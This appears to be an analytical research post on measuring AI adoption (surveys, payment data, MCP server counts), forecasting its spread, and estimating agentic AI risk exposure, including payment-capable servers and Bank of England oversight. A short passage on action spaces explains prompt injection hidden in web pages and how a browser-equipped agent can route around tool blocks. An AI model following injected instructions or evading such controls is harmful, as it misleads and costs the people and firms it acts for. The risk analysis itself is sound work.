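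Census results by firm size support the same conclusion. Willison (2026) charts them in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* up to October 2026, when about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 24% of those with 20 to 49. No weighting of these size groups can raise the average above about 41%.

Large firms also make up a far greater share of the executive survey than of the economy, but this explains little of the difference. If the surveyed firms had used AI at the Census rates for October 2026, taking 24% for all firms with fewer than 50 employees, about 31% would have been users. The actual figure was 69% before weighting by employment, and the survey was almost a year earlier.

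Much of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The Census Bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. The list can remind people of uses they wouldn't otherwise think of as AI. Counting only large language models lowers the executives' figure from 78% to 54%.

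Only 10–11% of respondents to the Census survey don't know whether their firm uses AI. Even if all of their firms used it, the rate of AI use would be about 29%. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report AI use. Those with an interest in AI may also have been more willing to answer.

Reweighting can't resolve the conflict between the Census and worker surveys. Firms that report using AI employ 32% of workers, but 41% of workers report using it, so many of those workers must be at firms that reported no use. An employee who drafts emails with ChatGPT may answer yes while the manager answers no, either because the manager doesn't know about it or doesn't consider it a business use. The time period explains some of the conflict, since the worker survey's 41% has no time limit. But 35% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week alone, which is still more than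 32%.

### What the other benchmarks count

More recent benchmarks define AI use in other ways. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the latest Census figure, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) covers payments to AI companies recorded by Ramp, the corporate card company. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses in Britain for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026). Ingham (2026) summarises the results in *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*.

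| Benchmark | What counts as use | Period | Share of businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Ramp | A payment for an AI product or service | September 2026 | More than 50% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Current use of AI technologies, according to an executive | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
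| UK government | Use of at least one AI technology | January to April 2026 | 32% |

The FRED Blog post describes Ramp's figure as a share of "all businesses", but the series covers only Ramp's customers. Ramp's figure is about twice the Census estimate, even though it leaves out free tools and AI built into other software. Ramp's customers are probably much more interested in AI than other firms, and some firms with an AI subscription may also answer no to the Census question.

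The 69% from Yotzov and colleagues isn't independent support for the Atlanta Fed's 78%, because the Atlanta survey supplied the US part of their data. A high adoption rate can also go with light use, as executives in the four countries used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

The British results are similar in this respect. The share of businesses using AI doubled from 16% in the previous year's survey, but only 14% of businesses considered AI highly or critically important to their operations. A separate survey by the ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that the average number of AI technologies per business had changed little since 2023. Over roughly the same period, AI use among businesses with at least ten employees rose from 12% to 35%, according to CMS's *Rising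 AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026).

### Computing makes up 2% of work and 92% of tool downloads

The measures also disagree about what people use AI for. Stein converted the results of several studies into the same occupational groups. The table shows the share belonging to computer and mathematical occupations.

| Source | What the share measures | Computer and mathematical share |
|---|---|---|
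| World workforce | Workers | 1.8% |
| Bing Copilot | Conversations | 6.5% |
| Comet, Perplexity's browser agent | Queries | 30.4% |
| Claude chat | Conversations | 36.0% |
| ChatGPT | Use | 36.6% |
| Claude API | API records | 51.7% |
| OpenRouter | Tokens | 58.0% |
| Published agent tools | Downloads | 92.0% |

Some of these differences come from the conversion. Microsoft's method for Bing Copilot matches conversations to general work activities, many of which belong to dozens of occupations. A request to find information therefore counts partly towards jobs far from computing, which spreads usage more evenly across occupations. Stein estimated the ChatGPT shares from a chart. So the gap between 6.5% and 36.6% is very weak evidence that ChatGPT users do more programming than Copilot users.

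The workforce figure is also approximate, because Stein used US proportions to divide broad global job categories into occupations. Even if the true share were three times as high, computing would still be heavily overrepresented in every row except Bing Copilot's.

Claude's data give an idea of how large the conversion errors can be. In an appendix table to Stein's paper, computing's share of Claude chat is 53% when use is classified by type of task and 44% when it is classified by occupation. For the Claude API in November 2025, the table lists computing's share as 52%, while Anthropic's own report lists it as 46%. Leaving out records that don't match any occupation and rescaling the rest could produce this difference, though the table's notes don't mention this step.

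Comparing Claude chat with the Claude API gives the best evidence of a real difference, because Anthropic labels both in much the same way. Computing's share is 16 percentage points higher through the API in Stein's table and 12 points higher in Anthropic's figures. Education makes up 16% of chat use but 4% of API use, while office work makes up 8% of chat use and 15% of API use.

The 92% for agent tools is high in large part because it is based on installs from sites that mainly serve programmers. When Stein applied the same occupational groups to uses recorded by Smithery, computing's share was 66% or 72%, depending on whether each use counted once per server or once per tool. Roughly 20 points of the 92% may therefore come from the choice of source. OpenRouter's 58% is a share of tokens, which gives extra weight to long coding prompts.

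I think the rise from chat to API to agent tools is real, but its size is very uncertain. Computing can also have a high share of logged use even when many other workers use AI, because programmers use it so much more than everyone else. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI, but in only 40% of occupations do at least half use it.

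### Reweighting to a known population

If a sample has too many firms of one type, a researcher can reweight it to match a population whose make-up is known:

adjusted rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × rate of AI use in the sampled group)

Suppose a card company has 1,000 business customers, of which 400 are technology firms. Of the technology firms, 80% pay for AI, compared with 40% of the others, so the overall rate is 56%. If technology firms are 5% of all firms in the country, the adjusted rate is 42% (0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 40%).

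This assumes that the card company's other customers resemble other firms across the country. They may be younger and more comfortable with software. If only 20% of non-technology firms nationally pay for AI, the true rate is 23%, and reweighting has removed less than half of the error. Adding age or location to the groups helps only if it captures what makes these customers different, and no business register records how keen a firm is on new software.

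Large adjustments also reduce precision. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted responses that would be as precise is:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but gave 38% of the responses to the Atlanta Fed's survey. Reweighting the survey's 1,032 responses to match the national mix of firm sizes would reduce the effective sample size to about 436.

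The Census Bureau has a much better sample, but it also relies on assumptions about firms that don't answer. It contacts about 200,000 businesses for each survey, and about 20,000 responded to each of the last four surveys of 2025.

### Following the same firms

A fixed panel helps distinguish a change in AI use from a change in who is in the sample. The Census survey is only partly a panel, because it divides 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys a different group every two weeks. One survey can therefore differ from the next just because different firms answered. Willison averages six surveys at a time, which covers every group once, while Allen averages four, which leaves out two groups each time.

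Fixed panels become less representative as new firms open. Suppose 20% of firms use AI, both in the panel and nationally. If new firms then replace a tenth of the country's businesses, and half of the new firms use AI, the national rate rises to 23% but the panel still shows 20%. This error is likely in practice, since Yotzov and colleagues found lower AI use at older firms.

Businesses' past experience with a survey can also affect their answers. Allen suggests that businesses accustomed to the Census Bureau's earlier, narrower question may still think the newer one covers only substantial use of AI.

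### Joining old and new series

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then broadened the question to cover any business function. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, contrasts a business that needs AI to make what it sells with one that uses it only to automate customer service. A shop whose only use of AI is an agent that handles refunds could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

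The old series ended at about 10% and the new one began at about 18%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). In the year to September 2025, the old rate rose by about 0.3 percentage points a month. At that pace, real growth would account for only about one point of the eight-point gap.

To join the series properly, the bureau could have asked half of the firms each question during the same weeks. Researchers would still have to choose how to adjust the earlier figures. Suppose both questions had run in the same month, with the old one giving 10% and the new one 18%. A year earlier, the old rate was about 6%. Multiplying it by 1.8 gives 10.8%, which implies that AI use grew by about seven points over the year. Adding eight points instead gives 14%, which implies growth of four points.

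A single adjustment would also be wrong for many industries. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing when the question changed. The safest approach is to show a break in the chart, as Willison does with the label "Series not comparable".

Willison reports that the executive order on "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for AI, now affects the Census Bureau. If the Bureau uses that term in its question, it could cause another break, because firms' answers could change even if what they do does not.

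### Linking logs to surveys

Logs record what people did with one product, while surveys can cover every tool they use. Linking the two for the same people reveals errors in each. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, and 300 appear in the logs of its approved AI assistant. In a survey, 500 report using AI at work. Of those 500, 280 also appear in the logs, so the other 220 probably use something else, such as a personal ChatGPT account. The remaining 20 people in the logs answered no in the survey, perhaps because they had forgotten using the assistant or didn't think of it as AI.

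This is particularly useful in large organisations, because the ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how many of their employees use AI. But people usually have to agree to the link, and those who agree may not be representative. In Anthropic's linked sample of Claude users, for example, people with computing jobs were heavily overrepresented. Reweighting could correct the mix of occupations, but it couldn't show how people who have never used Claude behave.

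### Combining indicators

Averaging several indicators doesn't remove a bias they share. Tool downloads, router traffic and public code all overrepresent software developers, so their average would too. Averaging also doesn't help when the indicators measure different things. The mean of the Census Bureau's 24.6%, Ramp's 50% or more and the executives' 69% is about 48%, which isn't the rate for any particular group of firms.

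Allen instead recommends choosing the survey that fits the question: the Census survey for the share of firms using AI, the worker survey for the share of workers using it, and the executive survey for an upper bound on access to AI at work. Indicators with different weaknesses can still corroborate the direction of change. The Census, Ramp and UK government figures have all risen, though by very different amounts.

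Some estimates multiply figures from several sources, as Microsoft does with telemetry, device counts and mobile traffic. Each extra source fills a gap but adds its own assumptions. Correcting for classifier errors also requires more data, in the form of new hand-labelled samples.

### How many public MCP servers are there?

Overlap between two incomplete lists can help to estimate how much both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They tag some fish, release them, and later see what share of a new catch has tags. For two lists, the formula is:

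estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

Cohere's dataset contains 85% of the 56,053 servers on an earlier list called MCPZoo, or about 47,600. If it contains the same share of all other public servers, its main count of 123,069 gives an estimated total of about 145,000. But Cohere also describes the dataset as 85% of MCPZoo plus roughly 66,000 other servers, which adds up to only about 113,600 and lowers the estimate to about 134,000.

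The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a server more likely to be on the other. In practice, both lists are likely to include servers that are popular or appear in several directories. A hypothetical population of 200,000 servers shows how much this could matter:

| | Public servers | List A | List B | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 100,000 | 48,000 | 95,000 | 45,600 |
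| Hard to find | 100,000 | 8,000 | 28,000 | 2,240 |
| All | 200,000 | 56,000 | 123,000 | 47,840 |

In this example, the list sizes and overlap are almost the same as in the real data, and the true total is 200,000 servers. The formula gives only about 144,000 because the lists overlap mostly among servers that are easy to find. The total in the real data could therefore also be well above 145,000.

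Other errors would make the estimate too high. If developers deleted some of MCPZoo's servers before Cohere collected its data in May 2026, or renamed them so that the lists no longer matched, the overlap would be too small. I expect the lists' shared bias toward prominent servers to matter more, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this. With a third list, researchers could test whether servers on any two lists are unusually likely to appear on the remaining one.

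Private servers, which companies keep on their own networks, cannot appear in any public directory, so they affect neither the lists nor the overlap between them. The estimate would therefore stay between 134,000 and 145,000 however many private servers companies built, and adding more public lists would not reveal them.

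## Can these measures predict how fast AI will spread?

A measure that gets the level of AI use wrong can still be useful for forecasting if its error stays the same over time. For example, a survey that always detects half of the firms that use AI will still give the right growth rate. The forecaster then has to choose a curve to extend the data and needs some evidence that the curve works.

### Early data don't fix the ceiling

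New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. The usual model of this S-shaped path is the logistic curve:

share at time t = ceiling / (1 + e^(−speed × (t − midpoint)))

The ceiling is the share the technology eventually reaches. The speed determines how steep the curve is, and the midpoint is when use reaches half the ceiling and grows fastest. Far below the ceiling, the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so early data contain very little information about the ceiling.

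Suppose 1% of firms use AI agents in one period and 2% in the next. Logistic curves with ceilings of 20% and 100% can both pass through these two points.

| Period | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| 6 | 13.8% | 25.4% |
| 7 | 16.5% | 40.7% |

Both curves predict about 4% for the third period, but four periods later they predict 16% and 41%. Waiting for the third figure would barely help tell the curves apart, because their predictions for it differ by only 0.16 percentage points. A random sample of 20,000 firms, about as many as answer each US Census survey, has a margin of error of about 0.27 points.

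Evidence from places with high adoption can narrow the range of plausible ceilings. Microsoft estimates that 73% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates use AI, so use in other rich, well-connected countries is unlikely to level off at 20%. Early adopters of agents that act without approval are much harder to find, because so few measures cover these agents.

### Three curves for agent tools

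In Stein's data, monthly downloads of MCP servers rose from 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. That is a 175-fold increase in 13 months:

doubling time = 13 × ln 2 / ln 175 = 1.7 months

This calculation uses only the first and last months. Stein instead fitted curves to the whole series, using a different type for each quantity.

| Quantity | Curve | What the curve assumes |
|---|---|---|
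| Total downloads | A × e^(kt) | Growth never slows |
| Action tools' share of downloads | L − (L − starting share) × e^(−kt) | The share rises fastest at the start, then approaches a limit, L |
| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | L − e^(a + bt + ct²) | The share approaches a limit, but its pace can vary more |

None of these is a logistic curve. A logistic curve doesn't suit total downloads well, because one developer can install the same server every day, so the count has no natural maximum.

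The estimated limit for general-purpose tools is 55% of downloads, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 100%. Their share had already reached 50% by February 2026, so the interval includes every possible limit from that level up. The curve accounts for 84% of the variation in the monthly shares, but it gives almost no guidance about where the trend will end.

The equivalent interval for published servers, rather than downloads, is 21% to 21%, which is so narrow because the share hardly moved during those 16 months. Both intervals assume that Stein chose the right type of curve, so the real uncertainty is larger.

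### What has happened since February 2026

If downloads had kept doubling every 1.7 months, they would have reached about 500 million a month by November 2026. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* counts 99 million downloads in the 30 days to 5 December, from the same two sites that Stein used.

The extrapolation was therefore about 2.3 doublings too high, which is slightly better than a forecast of no growth, which would have been 2.8 doublings too low. Even this small advantage is uncertain, because AgentMarketIndex has download figures for 24,806 servers and Stein had them for 3,854. If the total for a comparable set of servers is below about 84 million downloads, the forecast of no growth was more accurate.

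Ten servers account for 64 million of the 99 million installs, so a forecast of total downloads depends largely on those ten. A change in how one of them is distributed could make the forecast wrong.

Other records of MCP's growth give very different rates:

| Measure | Period | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server downloads (Stein, then AgentMarketIndex) | February to November 2026 | About 7-fold | 3.2 months |
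| Downloads of MCP development kits | Year to November 2026 | Nearly 8-fold | 4 months |
| MCP tool calls by ChatGPT users | January to August 2026 | 98-fold | 1.1 months |
| Tool calls to Neon's server | From August 2026 | 14% a week | 1.2 months |

The second row covers the code that developers use to build MCP software and comes from *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026). The third comes from *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026) reports figures for Neon, which sells databases.

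Tool calls are growing much faster than downloads. One likely reason is that people increasingly connect chatbots to remote servers, which they don't need to install. Downloads could then level off while tool use keeps rising, and a forecaster relying on downloads would mistake this for the end of rapid growth. But the two high growth figures, 98-fold and 14% a week, may be unrepresentative. The foundation looks after the protocol and Neon wants customers, so both have reason to publicise rapid growth, and neither figure shows how small the starting level was.

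### Can the world's chips keep up?

Agents run on chips, so computing capacity limits how much work they can do. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates from chip sales that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Raw computing capacity understates the improvement partly because a model writes its output one token at a time, and the chip's memory speed often limits how fast it can do this.

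If agents start by using 1% of this capacity and their computing needs grow as fast as Stein's downloads did, about 120-fold a year, they would need 26% of the capacity available by then after one year, and all of it after about 17 months. Starting from 0.1% would delay this by only eight or nine months. Growth at this rate can't last long, even if firms are keen to use agents.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares growth in supply and demand directly. It estimates that capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold. The levels are much less certain:

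| | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Possible demand at current prices | 200 million to 4 billion |
| Possible supply from Nvidia's latest chips, with short requests | 20 billion |
| Possible supply from the same chips, with very long requests | 500 million |

At those growth rates, demand could already exceed supply, or could take more than four years to catch up with it. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely near if the trends continue, especially for agents, whose requests tend to be long. Token use can also grow faster than capacity for a while if users move to smaller models.

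The capacity estimates are a useful check on claims about how intensively people use AI, but they hardly limit estimates of how many people will adopt it. Millions of new users who each ask one question a week would need very little computing power. Spare capacity also doesn't create demand. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, but firms may not have work for all of them.

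### Google Calendar and the case for an early signal

Tool data might show which uses are coming next, even if they can't predict the size of the market. On 5 December 2024, a developer published an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar. Anthropic added a built-in calendar tool to Claude four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August. Stein uses this case to argue that public tools are early indicators. In a second example, a server for Coinbase's cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April.

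Both sequences are real, but Stein picked them after knowing how they ended. Someone with no tool data could also have guessed that calendars would come early, because a calendar is an obvious thing to connect to an assistant. The server appeared within two weeks of the protocol's launch. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) marked the second anniversary of that launch in late November.

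To judge how well public servers predict built-in tools, a researcher also needs the cases where the prediction failed. Suppose 500 apps have public servers on a given date, and over the next year the main chatbots add built-in tools for 20 apps, 16 of which were among the 500. Public servers came first in 80% of the launches, but only 3.2% of the apps with servers got a built-in tool. If a list of the 40 most popular office apps included 14 of the 20, it would be a far more efficient predictor, since 35% of the apps on it got one.

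A built-in calendar tool also shows only that the feature is available. Even a reliable four-month warning of product launches wouldn't show how many people will use the products.

### How to run a fair test

A backtest checks a forecasting method against events that have already happened. The researcher picks a past date, such as 1 March 2025, and uses only the information available then to forecast which tools Claude and ChatGPT will add within six months. The researcher repeats this from several later dates without changing the rules. Job postings need the same test, because they may appear before or after a firm starts using AI.

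It is hard to reconstruct the data as it stood at a past date. Stein kept only GitHub projects that had at least one star at the time of collection. A server published in December 2024 that earned its first star the following summer would therefore appear in the December data, even though it had no stars then. Any tools its developer added after December would appear there too. A language model used to label old tools may also have learned from later text which ones became popular.

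The method must also beat a simple baseline. For product launches, that could be the list of popular apps. For downloads, it could be a forecast of no growth, or a forecast that the last three months' growth will continue.

For yes-or-no events, a common measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Low scores are easy to get when events are rare. In the example with 500 apps, someone who gave every app a 3.2% chance would score about 0.03 without knowing anything about the apps. The score is therefore informative only when compared with the baseline's score on the same events.

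For quantities such as downloads, a researcher can measure the error in doublings, as above, and check whether about 95% of outcomes fall within the 95% intervals. Stein fitted the curves to all 16 months, which left no later months to test them on. Sixteen months would allow only a weak test anyway, because they contain at most two separate six-month forecasts if the first few months are needed to fit the curve. Microsoft's country estimates offer many more cases, but they aren't fully independent, because one popular new chatbot can raise AI use in dozens of countries at once.

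### Do organisations or agents set the pace?

Without a tested method, forecasts of AI's spread depend heavily on what the forecaster thinks slows it down. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can spread only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. They cite electricity as a precedent. Factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their layout and work around them, which took decades. A bank that wants agents to approve loans likewise has to reorganise jobs, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

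Some of the best recent evidence for this view comes from Yotzov and colleagues' survey, in which executives reported light use and small effects, and from the slow, steady rise in Microsoft's global estimate. However, the survey ended in January 2026, before much of this year's growth in agents, and its question about the previous three years could hide a recent change.

Others expect agents to shorten the process because they can do some of the adapting themselves. For example, a firm used to need engineers to connect a chatbot to its order system, but an agent can write that connection or click through the web page that staff already use. Stein interprets the growing share of AI-assisted servers as a sign that human developers no longer limit how fast new tools appear.

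Spending and traffic support this side. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that long, multi-step agent jobs now dominate the traffic AI models handle in real products, and that business spending on OpenAI's agents overtook spending on ChatGPT in April. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, and says the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

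I find a figure about mathematicians more striking, because a few heavy users can't produce it. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of this rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit AI use, and only 6% of the preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Still, the share grew sixfold in four months, far faster than anything in the business surveys.

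Fast adoption by mathematicians doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about barriers such as needing approval from a manager, a regulator or a legal department. A mathematician can start using AI without any of these approvals, so individuals can adopt it quickly while organisations change slowly.

A better test would follow a fixed group of firms and measure how long each new AI feature takes to go from release to routine use. If agents speed up adaptation, the delay should shrink even for features that need a manager's approval, such as unattended refunds. If organisations determine the pace, the delay might shrink for drafting replies but not for refunds.

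A researcher measuring how fast features spread would have to include those that haven't yet caught on. Features released six months ago can only be in routine use already if they spread within six months. Averaging adoption times for only the features that caught on would therefore make adoption appear to speed up even if the pace hadn't changed.

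## What do these measures say about exposure to agentic AI risk?

Even a perfect forecast of how many firms will use agents wouldn't show how much harm the agents will do. An agent that renames a million files may cause less damage than one that sends a single large payment to the wrong account. Risk exposure, the amount of agent activity where a failure or misuse could cause harm, is only one part of the calculation:

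expected harm = sum over all settings of (actions × chance of a harmful failure per action × loss per failure)

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month in three settings:

| Setting | Actions | Chance of harmful failure | Loss per failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files | 990,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $1 | $990 |
| Issuing refunds | 9,900 | 1 in 100 | $50 | $4,950 |
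| Making large bank transfers | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

The transfers make up 0.01% of the actions but 94% of the expected loss. A chart of total actions would almost entirely reflect file edits.

Telemetry can show how many actions agents take and, less reliably, in what setting. It is a poor way to estimate the chance of failure, because a log entry for a refund usually looks the same whether or not the customer deserved one. Estimating that chance requires testing the agent or checking a sample of its decisions. The losses from failures often fall on people outside the company that keeps the log, so estimating them requires complaints, insurance claims or bank records.

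### A falling share of irreversible actions can hide rising exposure

Anthropic estimated from its API traffic that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible actions, which is 8,000 per million calls. If volume grew from one million calls to ten million while that share halved, the number of irreversible actions would rise fivefold, to 40,000. Expected harm would then stay level only if the chance of failure multiplied by the average loss fell by 80%.

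The share of irreversible actions can also fall even if their number doesn't. If coding agents add a million file edits to the original million calls, the 8,000 irreversible actions drop from 0.8% to 0.4% of the total. Anthropic's sample is sensitive to this because it draws individual tool calls.

Irreversibility is also only a rough guide to harm. An agent can't take back an email to a customer, but most such emails do no damage. Showing a patient's records to the wrong person only involves reading data, but nobody can undo it.

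### Five attributes that widen what agents can do

Stein calls the set of actions that an agent's tools let it take its "action space", and argues that five changes in tools expand this space and can increase risk: from reading to acting, from constrained to unconstrained environments, from low to high stakes, from narrow to widespread use, and from human to AI authorship.

Access to the open web and tools that can act are most worrying in combination. An agent that browses the open web is more likely to encounter instructions that an attacker has hidden in a page, a technique called prompt injection. To carry out a harmful instruction, the agent also needs a tool that can act, such as one that sends email or cryptocurrency. In Stein's data, 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved action tools, while 95% of downloaded perception tools worked in constrained environments.

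General-purpose tools are also harder to control. A shop can block a refund tool by name in the agent's settings. But an agent with a browser may be able to issue the same refund through the web page staff use, and blocking the browser would also stop the agent's harmless work.

Scale matters because a fault in a widely used tool can affect many industries and countries at once. Stein used the internet addresses of computers that downloaded action tools to estimate where people use them. About half of the downloads came from the US, 20% from Western Europe and 5% from China. The estimate covers only 528 of the 11,174 servers with action tools, and only downloads from the Python Package Index (PyPI) up to October 2025. An internet address shows where a computer is rather than who runs it, so a British firm whose agents run in an American data centre would count as American. A national regulator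 would therefore learn little about its own firms from these figures.

AI authorship is the weakest of the five as a measure of exposure. Stein worries that agents could build tools for other agents faster than people can oversee them, but a handwritten tool for bank transfers can add far more exposure than an AI-written weather tool, which adds almost none. Authorship may be more relevant to the chance of failure, since Baumann and colleagues found more security flaws in code that agents wrote almost entirely by themselves.

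### Is a tool as consequential as the job it resembles?

Stein judges a tool's stakes by the O\*NET survey score of the occupation it matches. Scores below 50 out of 100 count as low stakes and scores above 75 as high. Stein calls the absolute values "meaningless and imprecise" and leaves them off the main chart, so the exact cut-offs don't deserve much weight.

The chart plots each occupation's stakes against the number of action tools that match it. The fitted curve explains only about 3% of the variation, so an occupation's stakes barely predict how many tools developers have built for it. Finance does have more tools than the curve predicts, as Stein highlights, but many occupations will be far from a curve that fits this badly.

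A poor fit doesn't show whether the stakes of a job match the stakes of its tools. Stein's examples suggest the two can be very different. One server in the low-stakes category can grade students in bulk, so a mistake could affect an entire class. The categories can also overstate the stakes, as with medical tools that only process images.

The survey also covers decisions that people make at human speed. A clerk might approve 40 refunds a day, while an agent with the same permissions could issue thousands before anyone noticed a problem. Occupational stakes are good enough for deciding which tools to examine first, but estimating risk requires details of the tool itself. For a refund tool, these include the largest payment it can make, how many payments it can make per hour and whether the shop can reverse them. Stein suggests that future work classify actions by features such as reversibility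 and duration.

### From 47 payment servers to 1,578

The most developed use of Stein's data concerns payments. The UK AI Security Institute built the monitor as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, which wants early warning of agents that move money. A language model read each MCP server's description and scored what it could do:

| Score | Payment ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Shows information, such as past payments |
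| 2 | Creates a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pays through another company, such as PayPal |
| 4 | Pays directly, for example with cryptocurrency |

According to Stein, the number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, but the chart's caption describes the same count as servers with "any tools for payments". If the caption is right, the total may include servers that can only display a balance. Six people who checked the scores agreed with the model 83% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42, so the boundaries between categories are also uncertain.

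An earlier summary of Stein's results put the number of these servers at just over 1,200 in January 2026. Either nearly a quarter of the servers appeared in the following month, or the way they were counted changed between the two versions.

The number of payment servers grew 34-fold, while the number of all public tools grew 36-fold over the same period. Comparing servers with tools is rough, but it doesn't suggest that developers were turning towards payments in particular. The increase still matters because exposure depends on how much agents can do with money, not on payments' share of all tools.

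A regulator could reasonably infer that connecting an agent to a payment system has become much easier. The scores also show a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse and often receive less oversight. That is a good reason to interview the companies behind the most popular servers and ask for their usage data.

The count doesn't show how many payments agents made, how much money they moved or who lost money. It gives a student's unused project the same weight as a server that handles millions of pounds. It also doesn't show whether a person approved each payment, because a server that scores 4 can run inside an application that always asks for approval first.

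The measures also leave out many of the ways an agent can make a payment. Stein gave the labelling model an example in which a server that can run any command on a computer scores 0, though an agent could use it to pay for something online. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes separate protocols that let agents use online checkouts. An agent that pays this way may not need an MCP server.

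The Bank of England's own assessment shows that a count of AI tools can be a poor measure of danger. In an April 2026 letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to use advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) records a request for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. By June, Breeden was saying that existing frameworks hadn't anticipated autonomous agents and that human review of every action was unlikely to be realistic, as Seers (2026) reported for Reuters.

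Payment companies could provide much better data, because they record actual payments. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, proposes using this infrastructure to monitor and control agents. Stein recommends tracking agents' share of all transactions, and whether their payments cluster in particular markets or at particular times.

To count agent payments, a payment company has to know when an agent is paying. If the agent uses its owner's card, the transaction may look like any other. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, plans a framework that covers agents' identity and the authority people delegate to them, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). With a reliable way to identify agents, companies could count their payments, at least those that pass through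 regulated companies.

### Rare actions and shared models

A random sample can miss the actions that account for most of the risk. In the example with three settings, a researcher who samples 10,000 of the million actions has a 37% chance of finding none of the 100 large transfers. The average risk score would then look reassuring because the sample left out the source of nearly all the expected loss. Anthropic acknowledges that its averages can obscure the riskiest deployments. A better design would sample rare, consequential actions at a higher rate and weight the results afterwards.

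Averages also don't show whether failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent that has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten firms have one each day, and the number practically never exceeds 30. Now suppose all the agents use the same model and fail only when a bad update makes them all fail, which happens on one day in a hundred. The average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 firms have a serious failure on the same three or four days a year.

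The loss per failure can also rise when many agents act together. One agent withdrawing a firm's money from a bank does little damage, but thousands doing so in the same minute could cause a run. Multiplying the number of withdrawals by the usual loss would underestimate the damage. Stein notes that such structural risks remain mostly theoretical.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among people from banks, technology companies and universities about how shared dependencies can cause correlated failures even when firms use different models. For example, two banks might use rival models but rely on the same cloud provider. Members also said that firms may get little notice when a supplier changes a model. Some questioned whether AI-driven markets pose risks that older forms of automated trading did not.

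Breeden's letter describes ongoing simulations, run with partners abroad, of when trading agents might all buy or sell together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information.

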